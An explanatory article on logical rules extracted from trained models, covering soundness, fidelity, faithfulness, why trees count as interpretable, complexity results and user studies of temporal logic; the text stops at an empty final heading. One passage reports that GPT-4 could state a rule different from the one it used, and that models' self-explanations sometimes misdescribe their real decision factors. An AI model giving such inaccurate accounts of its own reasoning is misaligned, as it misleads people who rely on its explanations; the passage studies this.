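# Logical rules and programs extracted from trained models: how they are obtained, why they count as interpretable, and whether they are faithful

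## What is a logical explanation of a trained model?

A logical explanation of a trained model is a set of statements in the language of logic or programming, such as "if A and not B, then C", offered as a description of what the model does. Researchers have derived such statements from neural networks since 1988, according to *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), which reviews 89 papers. A bank's compliance officer can compare a rule with the bank's lending policy, which isn't possible with a few million weights. What a rule means as a description of a model depends on a few definitions, and researchers don't all use the same terms for them.

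A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns another list of numbers or a category as output. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network computes one definite function, but knowing all the weights does not make it easy to understand. Wurm (2025) observes in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that people can often only evaluate the function one input at a time.

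### The loan neuron

Logical statements are built from predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of something. For example, "has steady income" is true or false of a loan applicant, and "is parent of" is true or false of a pair of people. The connectives "and", "or" and "not" build larger statements. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, "A or B" is true when at least one part is true, and "not A" is true when A is false. A rule is a conditional, "if body, then head", that is claimed to hold for every input in a stated range.

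Take a single neuron with three inputs, each 0 or 1, which gives eight possible combinations. Input *a* is 1 if a loan applicant has collateral, *b* is 1 if she has a steady income, and *c* is 1 if she has no past default. The neuron outputs "approve" when 2a + b + c is at least 2 and "refuse" otherwise.

| a | b | c | 2a + b + c | Neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
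| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | approve |

The approvals are the four rows with collateral, plus the row with steady income and a clean record but no collateral. So the neuron computes "a or (b and c)" on every input.

Trained weights are rarely this tidy, but the same logic applies. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) work through a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. With 0/1 inputs, it computes "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)". Raising the threshold from 0.52 to 0.60 would not change this formula, because it records only the neuron's decisions and not how far the weighted sum was from the threshold.

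Every network with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output has an exact formula. To build it, one writes a conjunction, such as "a and not b and not c", for each row of the truth table where the output is yes, then joins the conjunctions with "or". *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), which revisits the early work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts on threshold neurons, uses this construction to show that such neurons can compute any truth table, and cautions that the formula can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Three inputs give eight rows and thirty give more than a billion, so the hard part is finding a formula short enough to read.

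The same function can be written as a decision list, a decision tree or a program. A decision list is a sequence of rules in which the first rule whose condition holds determines the output, such as "if a, approve; otherwise, if not b, refuse; otherwise, if c, approve; otherwise, refuse". A decision tree is a branching series of questions that leads to a decision. The first question might be whether there is collateral. If there is, the loan is approved; if not, the next question is whether there is a steady income. A program is a sequence of instructions that can store intermediate values and repeat steps, so it can handle inputs of any length, such as a whole payment history. For example, "start from b plus c, add 2 if there is collateral, approve if the total is at least 2" is a program that closely follows the neuron's arithmetic.

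The meaning of each line in a decision list depends on the lines above it. On its own, "if c, approve" is false of the loan neuron, which rejects an applicant with a clean record and nothing else. As the third line of the list, it means "if not a, and b, and c, approve", which is true.

Rules can also contain variables. "If x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" is a rule in Datalog, a simple logic language for databases, and it covers every trio of people in the database.

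### Soundness, completeness and fidelity

A rule is sound for a model if the model gives the rule's conclusion whenever the rule's conditions hold. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) defines a set of rules as sound if, on every dataset, the model produces every conclusion that the rules produce. The set is complete if, on every dataset, the rules produce every conclusion that the model produces, and it is equivalent to the model if it is both sound and complete.

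The rule "if a, approve" is sound for the loan neuron because the neuron approves all four applicants with collateral. A single counterexample makes a rule unsound, and "if b, approve" has one, since the neuron refuses the applicant who has a steady income but neither collateral nor a clean record. "If a, approve" is not complete, because it misses the applicant approved on b and c alone. Adding "if b and c, approve" makes the explanation complete. "If a or b or c, approve" is complete but not sound, because it covers every approval the neuron makes and adds two that it doesn't.

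A sound rule correctly describes the model, but it may be false of the world. Morris and Horrocks found networks that did well on test data and still had sound rules that were nonsensical. Such a rule shows that the model has learned something wrong, which may be what an auditor wants to find.

Rules extracted from large networks seldom match them exactly, so researchers usually report fidelity, the share of tested inputs on which the extracted logic gives the same output as the model. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* distinguished fidelity from accuracy, the share of test cases on which the output is correct. On a heart-disease dataset, their extracted decision tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. The tree was correct on 81.8% of them, and the network was correct on 84.5%.

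The policy "approve only if a" gives the loan to everyone with collateral and to nobody else. It agrees with the loan neuron on seven of the eight inputs, a fidelity of 87.5%. They disagree on applicants with a steady income and a clean record but no collateral. These are the only applicants the neuron approves without collateral, so the policy omits an entire route to a loan. Fidelity also depends on who is in the test set. It drops to 60% if 40 of 100 test applicants are of this kind and rises to 100% if none are, even though the policy still omits that route.

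Similar terms have different meanings in this literature. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define completeness as the share of input examples that the rules cover, so "if a, approve" would score one half. Wurm calls a set of rules "exhaustive" if it leaves at most one permitted output for each input. Wurm proves that if a finite set of ordinary if-then rules is exhaustive for a network with real-valued outputs and ReLU neurons, which use the activation function max(0, x), the network can only compute a constant. Each rule confines the output to some region without tying it to the exact input, so the function could be altered slightly and still satisfy the rules. For a network that outputs a price, such rules can give bounds but not the exact price. The result does not apply to the loan neuron because it outputs a category.

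### What the conditional claims

Wurm writes a rule as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where N is the network, φ is a condition on the input x, and ψ is a condition on the output. The rule holds if the implication is true for every x. A single input that meets φ and whose output violates ψ quickly refutes the rule, but confirming a rule is harder. Wurm proves that checking whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

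A rule whose condition never occurs has no counterexamples, so it is vacuously true. Suppose that, among a bank's actual customers, nobody with collateral has ever defaulted, so the condition "a and not c" never occurs. Over those customers, "if a and not c, refuse" and "if a and not c, approve" are both true of the loan neuron. Over all eight possible inputs, only the second rule is true. A rule is therefore an incomplete claim unless it states the range of inputs it covers.

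The conditional also does not state a cause. Suppose every homeowner among the bank's customers has collateral. Then "if the applicant owns a home, approve" is true for those customers, although home ownership is not an input to the neuron.

A rule like "if a, approve" also doesn't establish what would happen if a were false. It applies to an applicant with collateral, a steady income and a clean record, but the neuron would still have approved her without the collateral. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, separates two questions: which minimal aspects of an input guarantee the decision, and which minimal changes to the input would produce a different one. For this applicant, collateral alone guarantees approval, and so do income and record together. The smallest change that would lead to a refusal is removing the collateral and one of the other two. An applicant who wants to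 know what to change needs an answer to the second question, which takes some further reasoning to derive from a list of sound rules.

### Behaviour, computation and words

Saying that a model "yields" a rule can mean that the rule is true of the model's behaviour, that it describes a step of the model's computation, or that the model outputs the rule in words.

Three small networks can give the same answers to all eight applicants but compute them in different ways. The first is the loan neuron. The second has a hidden neuron that outputs 1 when b + c is at least 2, and an output neuron that approves when a plus that hidden value is at least 1. The third follows a recipe in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) for encoding any truth table in two layers. It has eight hidden neurons, each of which responds to exactly one row of the table, and an output neuron that approves for five of those rows.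 The rule "if b and c, approve" is sound for all three networks, but only the second computes "b and c" as a step. The loan neuron computes a single sum, with no separate value for "b and c", and the third network has a hidden neuron for each applicant but none for "b and c".

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, makes a similar distinction, following the philosopher Martin Davies. A network conforms to a rule if its inputs and outputs match the rule. It has tacit knowledge of the rule if some structure inside it is the common cause of its outputs in all the cases the rule covers. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform to both "pointy ears, so cat" and "slitted pupils, so cat". Testing it on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule better describes its behaviour, but not whether a structure inside it is the common cause of that behaviour.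 To learn about the structure, researchers have to intervene inside the network, for instance by forcing a hidden neuron to 0 and seeing which outputs change.

Faithfulness, unlike fidelity, is agreement between the extracted logic and the computation that produces the outputs. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable and want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees.

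Only language models can state a rule in words on request. In experiments for *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), researchers showed GPT-4, a model from 2023, a series of labelled sets of objects and asked it to describe the rule it had inferred and to classify new objects. They noted that the model could report a different rule from the one it was using, so they tested whether the stated rule would have produced the model's own classifications. This check is sensible, but passing it is evidence only that the rule matches the model's behaviour, not that the model used the rule to compute its answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several findings that models' explanations, though often plausible, sometimes systematically fail to describe the factors behind their decisions.

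So evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, with one exception. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation is not faithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. But an explanation that leads to the same decisions may still be unfaithful, as the three loan networks show. A rule can also describe a real internal step without being true of the outputs. If we cut the connection from the hidden neuron to the output, the network still computes "b and c" but no longer uses the result to approve anyone.

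### Local and global rules, extracted and built-in rules

A global rule covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, and a local rule covers one decision or a limited region of inputs. For example, "if b, approve" is false of the loan neuron in general but sound for applicants with no past default. Local rules can therefore be shorter, but they mislead anyone who applies them outside their region.

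The other distinction is where the rules come from. Post-hoc extraction derives rules from a model that was trained without regard to them. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, either by training a decision tree directly or by giving a network a logical structure. d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, describe KBANN, an early system that does the reverse of extraction. Its designers translate rules such as "B if C and not D and E" into the weights of a network, which can then also learn from data. The rules describe the network's computation at first, but once training changes the weights, somebody has to check whether they still do. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same caution to every model described as inherently interpretable. Their example is attention, the component of language models that weighs some parts of the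 input more heavily than others. Several researchers had treated it as readable by design before later studies cast doubt on whether it was faithful.

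## Why are rules and trees counted as directly interpretable?

The models that researchers most often describe as readable by design are decision trees, rules, and linear models, which add up weighted features. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+", which *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) quotes before arguing against it. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists the same three as the "recognized" interpretable models, reflecting a consensus among researchers. Some of the works it reviews approximate the difficulty of an explanation by its size, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules, but none of them measured how long people take to understand one.

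Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) divides interpretability into distinct properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work out its output from its description and an input in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive meaning. Lipton did not assume that all trees and rules have these properties, because a deep tree or a long rule list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

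Cynthia Rudin supplied the main practical motive in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misrepresent it. A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, she argued, because one that was right everywhere would be the black box itself. The loan neuron is a small exception, since "a or (b and c)" matches it on every input and is easier to read than the weights. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya and colleagues at IBM, 2019) presents a taxonomy that separates directly interpretable models from post-hoc explanations. It defines a directly interpretable model as one that most people can understand as it stands, and gives a small decision tree as an example. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini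 and colleagues, 2025) still sorts by type of model, dividing interpretable models into families based on feature importance, rules and instances.

### The argument in four steps

Assembled from these writers, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The description is the model. The tree on the page makes the decisions, so there is no gap between description and model where an error could hide.
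2. Each part has a meaning. A loan officer already understands "has collateral".
3. A person can run it. She can follow the tree from the top question to a decision with a pencil.
4. Its form resembles the reasons people give. "Because you have collateral" is how an officer would justify an approval, and it is also a path in a tree.

The fact that a rule set or tree is both the model and its description is, by itself, weak evidence that it is interpretable. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call an explanation introspective if its information comes from the process that made the decision and keeps its symbolic meaning. Otherwise it is a post-hoc rationalisation, which an outside observer could have produced. They note that a printout of every weight and activation in a neural network is arguably introspective too, but that nobody could use it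 except on trivial problems. Whether rules and trees count as directly interpretable therefore depends on whether their terms mean something to people, whether a person can work through the model, and whether it resembles the reasons people ordinarily give.

The first step does not apply to rules extracted from a trained network, because the network still makes the decisions. Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* that relying on a simpler surrogate requires two matches, one between the network and the surrogate and another between the surrogate and the person. An extracted tree can therefore be perfectly readable and still leave its reader wrong about the network. For example, a doctor who followed Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree without error would have mispredicted the network on 5.9% of test cases.

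### Translating, then predicting

The claim that a person can run the model has a formal version. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that the machine-learning conference ICML lists as *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call it inference equivariance. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of predicting, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. For a model that gives definite answers, the condition is

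τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

The left side is the model's prediction after translation, and the right side is the person's prediction from the translated input. For example, given the input (0, 1, 1), the loan neuron outputs 1, which translates as "approve". The input translates as "no collateral, steady income, clean record", and an officer who has learned the rule "collateral, or income and record" also predicts "approve". If the two sides agree on all eight inputs, the neuron satisfies the condition for that officer.

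A person can interpret a model without knowing its arithmetic. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero and colleagues use the example of Donald Duck, who has lost the manual to his thermostat. He turns the wheel to 6, and when he comes back the display reads 1 and he is sweating. He guesses that a higher setting means more heat and a lower number on the display, tries 4, and is comfortable, as he expected. He can use this mapping from wheel to heat to comfort to predict what the thermostat will do without knowing its electronics. If the mapping holds for only some wheel positions, the thermostat is interpretable to him only locally.

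In their 2026 paper, Barbiero and colleagues say that correct prediction is necessary but not enough, and they add three more conditions. They call all four conditions "symmetries", meaning transformations that preserve structure.

- Information invariance requires a much smaller summary Z of the input X that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. In symbols, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that X carries no further information about Y for someone who already has Z.
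- Concept-closure invariance requires the translation to preserve meaning. If the model's "black" covers certain objects, the user's word must cover the same ones, so "noir" is a sound translation and "un" is not.
- Structural invariance requires the model to belong to a class that the user can reason about.

Structural invariance makes interpretability relative to a person. The paper's example is a model of "exclusive or", which outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is yes. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce the model. A researcher who can also think in nonlinear functions of such sums can, so the model is interpretable to her but not to the student. By this standard, a tree is interpretable only if it is of a kind that the intended reader can work with.

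The extra conditions also have a practical purpose. A direct check of inference equivariance must go through every possible input, and n yes-or-no features have 2ⁿ combinations. If the bank's raw data include 100 monthly entries, each "paid" or "missed", there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible payment histories, too many for any computer to check. (Barbiero and colleagues say that a 10-by-10 black-and-white image, which has the same number of combinations, has more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the number is about fifty orders of magnitude smaller than that.) If the decision depends on the monthly entries only through "no past default", that one value can replace all 100, and the officer again has a table of only eight rows to check.

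Replacing D features with K concepts shrinks the table from a size exponential in D to one exponential in K. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that a check shorter than the full table is possible if and only if such a summary of the features exists, loses nothing relevant, and comes with a sound translation.

The eight-row check does save work, but it assumes that the model's internal value for "no past default" is right for all 1.3 × 10³⁰ histories, which someone still has to establish. If the network computes that value wrongly for some unusual pattern of payments, the check will not find the mistake, because every row takes the value as given.

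Barbiero and colleagues "hypothesise" that the four symmetries suffice and ask other researchers to validate them. They also answer several objections. One, which they attribute to a 2023 work by Murphy, is that interpretability depends too much on the user and the task for a universal mathematical definition ever to exist. They reply that three of their four conditions explicitly refer to the user, so a general definition can still give different results for different people. Another objection is that some desirable property may not follow from any symmetry. They reply that others can extend the list, which is fair, but it means that passing all four tests would not settle whether a model is interpretable.

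### Redundant conditions in tree paths

A tree's paths resemble the reasons people give less closely than they seem to. A sufficient reason for a decision is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if it contains a condition that could be removed without weakening this guarantee.

Every tree for the loan neuron has a path with a redundant condition, provided that each node tests a single feature. Suppose the tree tests collateral first. An applicant with a steady income and a clean record but no collateral follows a path that begins "no collateral". The path must also include income and record to end in approval, because approval without collateral requires both. But income and record guarantee approval by themselves, so "no collateral" is redundant.

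If the tree starts with income, an applicant with collateral but no steady income follows a path that begins "no steady income". The neuron approves her only because of her collateral, so the path must include collateral. Collateral is enough by itself, so "no steady income" is redundant. A tree that starts with the clean record has the same problem, because the clean record plays the same part in the formula as income.

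These paths make odd explanations. One would explain a customer's loan approval by her steady income, clean record and lack of collateral, although lacking collateral is not a reason to approve a loan. The pair of rules "if a, approve" and "if b and c, approve" avoids this problem. The decision list from the previous section still has it, because its third line applies only to people without collateral. Izza and colleagues conjecture that their results extend to decision lists.

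The number of unnecessary conditions in a path can grow without limit. Izza and colleagues consider the function "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) or ...", with n features in pairs. A tree for this function can contain a path that tests all n features and ends in yes only because both features in the last pair are true. With twenty features, the path has twenty conditions where two are enough, yet deleting any node would make the tree less accurate.

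It also happens in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, a commercial package called Interpretable AI and the older ITI. On average 32.1% of the paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI and 46.9% in trees from ITI. The datasets differ a lot. On one of letter shapes, only 1% of the paths from Interpretable AI were redundant. On a spam dataset, 76% of ITI's paths were, and they covered 98% of all possible inputs. (Real emails need not be spread over the possible inputs in that way.)

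However, the same paper gives evidence that the excess conditions can be removed quickly. An algorithm takes each condition on a path in turn, lets that feature take any value, and checks whether the remaining conditions still allow a path to the opposite decision. If they don't, it drops the condition. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for trees from Interpretable AI, compared with 70 seconds for training.

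A person can still run a tree that has redundant conditions, and a short program can repair the explanations. But the reader then relies on a computed explanation instead of the path itself, which is a good reason to be careful with the word "directly". If the program only trims the path, it can also miss other valid reasons. Suppose a tree checks for collateral first and approves anyone who has it. An applicant with collateral, income and a clean record gets the reason "collateral", which is correct and can't be trimmed. Her income and clean record would also have been enough for approval, but they aren't on her path.

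### Boundaries and vocabulary

Some simple ideas can't be expressed as a short tree. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a boundary at y = x. A tree that compares one feature at a time with a fixed number can only cut parallel to the axes, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. This splits one idea into many if-then-else rules, which they consider no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network.

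Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts, with both on a scale from 0 to 1 and applicants spread evenly over the square. A tree could approximate this policy by dividing income into k equal bands and setting one debt limit in each. It would misclassify 1/(4k) of applicants, so it would need 25 bands for an error of 1% and 250 for 0.1%. A loan officer could easily apply the 250-band tree, since each applicant requires only a few questions, but she could also read all 250 bands without noticing that the policy is "income above debts".

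The objection applies to the claim that a tree's form resembles people's reasons, and partly to the claim that its parts have meanings, because a limit such as "debt below 0.346" corresponds to nothing in the bank's policy. The obvious fix is to give the tree a better predicate, though a linear model would also work. If "income exceeds debts" is a single yes-or-no feature, the tree needs only one question. A tree's readability therefore depends heavily on the predicates available to it.

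Even a short rule can be hard to interpret if its predicates mean little to the reader. "If pixel 312 is darker than 0.4 and pixel 97 is lighter than 0.6, then cat" is easy to run, but a reader learns nothing about cats from it. Barbiero and colleagues cite concept closure as the reason researchers don't regard trees over individual pixels as interpretable. Guidotti and colleagues noted in 2018 that the usual definitions of interpretability assume the concepts in an explanation need no explanation themselves. An extracted rule such as "if neuron 7 and not neuron 12, refuse" violates that assumption.

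One reply is to attach human names to the internal values, or to build a network that must make its decisions through named concepts, but a name can be wrong even when the model predicts well. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues describe a translation that swaps the labels for "zero" and "one" and still predicts correctly whether a number is even.

The loan neuron has the same weakness. Its formula treats income and record identically, so an officer who swaps the two labels will still predict every decision correctly. Inference equivariance holds for her on all eight inputs. But she will tell a rejected applicant with a clean record and no steady income that the applicant's record is the problem. She would discover the mistake only by comparing the labels with the facts about applicants.

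### What complexity theory adds

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, tried to test whether trees deserve their reputation for interpretability without relying on people's opinions. They compared how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model's individual decisions. For a given question, they counted one class of models as more interpretable than another if the question was easier to answer for that class. They studied decision trees (in a slightly more general form), single neurons, and multilayer networks with ReLU activations, all with yes-or-no inputs.

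| Question about a decision | Trees | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most k features reverse it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these feature values guarantee it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Do some k feature values guarantee it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the unknown features lead to "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

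Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. As far as anyone knows, NP-complete problems are as hard as co-NP-complete ones, such as Wurm's rule check. #P-complete problems are the counting versions and are at least as hard. Computer scientists expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to stay hard even for a machine that could answer NP questions instantly.

These questions can be answered quickly for trees because each input follows only one path. To find the smallest change that reverses a decision, an algorithm works up from the leaves and records at each node the fewest features that must flip to reach the other outcome. Counting works the same way. Multilayer networks are harder because they can encode any logical formula. For instance, max(0, b + c − 1) equals 1 only when b and c are both 1, and max(0, 1 − b) computes "not b". A method that answered these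 questions quickly for every network would therefore answer them quickly for every formula, including those already known to be hard.

All four questions are easier to answer for trees than for multilayer networks, which agrees with trees' reputation for interpretability. But finding the shortest guarantee is easier for a single neuron than for a tree. The problem is NP-complete for a tree, while for a neuron an algorithm can rank the features by how much each contributes to the decision and check whether the top k are enough to guarantee it.

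This doesn't contradict the fast algorithm of Izza and colleagues, because "smallest" has two meanings. Their algorithm finds a reason from which no condition can be removed, but another reason may have fewer conditions. For the loan applicant who meets every condition, an algorithm that drops collateral first ends with "income and record", which it cannot shorten, and misses the shorter reason "collateral".

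Barceló and colleagues also showed that, if a standard conjecture holds, finding a small change that reverses the decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with 6, at least for a restricted kind of network.

These results support the part of the argument that concerns computers. A bank that uses a tree can quickly work out which changes would have reversed a refusal, and for a multilayer network there is no such guarantee. They do not establish that a person can run the tree or understand its predicates, and a tree over pixels has the same complexity as a tree over collateral and income. Barceló and colleagues are clear about this. They call their work a study of how a formal notion correlates with folk wisdom, say that the verdict depends on which questions one picks, and note that they consider explanations of single decisions and not of whole models. (Several of them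 later helped to design a query language, FOIL, for putting such questions in general.)

The hardness results also concern the worst case. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) warns against concluding from them that the problems can't be solved in practice. Solvers for NP-hard logical problems have improved greatly over two decades and often succeed on real instances.

The algorithms for trees also run in time polynomial only in the size of the tree, which can be enormous. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least 51 of 101 conditions. This policy can be stated in one sentence, computed by one neuron, or written as an m-of-n rule, a form that Guidotti and colleagues include among the recognised kinds of rule. In a tree, however, every path must test at least 51 conditions before the decision is certain, so the tree has at least 2⁵¹ leaves, more than two million billion.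 A tree that large is impractical to build, even though the algorithms are fast relative to its size.

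## Can people use the logic they are shown?

It takes experiments to learn what people can work out from a tree or formula, because complexity theory only shows what a computer can. For years, few researchers ran such experiments. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formulas in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, interpretable to humans. Only three cited any supporting social science, and none tested the claim on people other than their authors.

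Siu and his co-authors at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people could use the logic they were shown, and got poor results. Studies of plain if-then rules had more encouraging results, but the task was easier. Participants applied rules to one case at a time, while the MIT participants had to judge everything that a set of rules allowed.

### Checking a robot's rules

The MIT experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) defines the two main ones. Over a given window of time, "eventually p" means that p holds at one or more moments, and "always p" means that p holds at every moment.

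Suppose a robot starts at home and must fetch a flag and bring it back within 30 steps, without ever being next to an opponent. Someone gives it three constraints:

- always, from step 0 to step 30: not next to an opponent
- eventually, from step 0 to step 20: at the flag
- eventually, from step 0 to step 30: at home

In words, the robot never comes next to an opponent, reaches the flag by step 20, and is at home at some point up to step 30. This doesn't guarantee success, although it sounds right. The robot is at home at step 0, so it meets the third constraint before it moves, and it can then walk to the flag and stay there. A correct version puts one "eventually" inside another, so that at some step up to 20 the robot is at the flag and within the next 10 steps it is at home.

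Siu and his co-authors asked questions of this kind to 62 people, some from a pool of public volunteers and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. The questions were about a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification (a set of constraints), and chose one of three answers: every plan that obeys the constraints wins, no plan can obey them, or some plan obeys them and still loses.

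Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning that every permitted plan wins, so a participant who always answered "valid" would average about 50%.

Participants tended to answer "valid". Most of their answers were right for valid specifications but wrong for those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. In a safety check, this bias is worse than the opposite one because it leads people to miss failures.

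The researchers presented the specifications in three formats: raw formulas, indented English text, and decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. The length of the specifications, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, had no significant effect either.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little (rank correlation with the score: 0.28). But the 13 participants who knew the field well were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse having precise semantics with being interpretable to people. He also acknowledged that formal-methods specialists aren't really trained to check specifications this way.

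### Making people show their work

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them explore more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, with 55 participants and a simpler game. The robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid".

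A control group answered without any extra task. Two other groups used active learning, which here meant drawing paths for the robot. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path that obeyed it before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
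| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Active learning, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Every group did better than chance (50%), but the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The two that drew paths spent about twice as long on the task. With roughly 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also excluded eight people who had given up, so the figures cover only those who persisted. The rise from 45% in the first study to 65% in the second is not evidence of progress, because the second offered fewer answers to choose from. It also used longer specifications, of 43 to 97 symbols.

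The paths people drew help explain why the exercise did so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When the specification was valid, people who drew legal paths were more likely to answer correctly, but when it was invalid, legal paths went more often with wrong answers. Someone can draw three legal winning paths without ruling out a losing one, and can also correctly answer "invalid" because of a losing path that the specification forbids.

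One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, then checked whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people such edge cases automatically. They also suggest testing people whose work involves finding edge cases, such as lawyers and compliance officers.

### Misreading a short formula

People also misread formulas far shorter than these. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language that describes a sequence of separate steps and has an operator for "in the next step". They developed their questions with a class of 90 students, then tested 57 students, 29 researchers and 11 more students who reasoned aloud. All of them had met LTL before. The three tested groups got 23%, 15% and 24% of answers wrong when translating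 formulas into English, and 47%, 28% and 47% wrong when translating English into formulas.

One of the formulas, about a panel of coloured lights, was "Red ⇒ next(next(next(Red)))". An LTL formula with no "always" in front applies only to the first step, so this one means "if the red light is on now, it is on three steps from now". Four of the researchers and four of the 11 students who reasoned aloud misread it as if it began with "always", taking it to mean "whenever the red light is on, it is on again three steps later".

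Suppose the light is off at step 1, on at step 2, and off from then on. The formula is vacuously true of this sequence because the light is off at step 1. The "whenever" reading is false because the light is on at step 2 and off at step 5. An engineer who read the formula this way would wrongly believe that it rules out this sequence.

People had even more trouble with "until." "Red until Green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 treated it as if red could stay on forever without green ever coming on.

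Ordinary English may explain many of these errors. Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, reanalysed the mistakes that the researchers and the last group of students made when writing formulas. He connected 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes, and 12 of the students' 25, to meanings that English speakers supply from context. For example, "The door will open when you approach" can describe a single occasion or a standing habit. LTL needs an "always" to express the habit, and people left it out. "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset" implies an order of events, which the logical "and" does not.

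Gordon classified the mistakes alone and can't rule out that some were random slips. His analysis also covers how people write formulas, not how they read them, though the misreading of the red-light formula involves the same confusion about "always". If he is right, translating a formula into English brings the ambiguity back, which may be one reason the English text did not help the MIT participants.

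Teaching may reduce such errors. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) presents teaching software built around them. One of its examples is the sentence "the blue light turns on exactly once", which is easily mistranslated as "eventually, blue is on and from the next step it is always off". A light that flashes five times also satisfies this formula, because blue is on at the last flash and always off afterwards. Four answers from the researchers in the earlier study contained the same kind of error.

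### Plain rules, trees and tables

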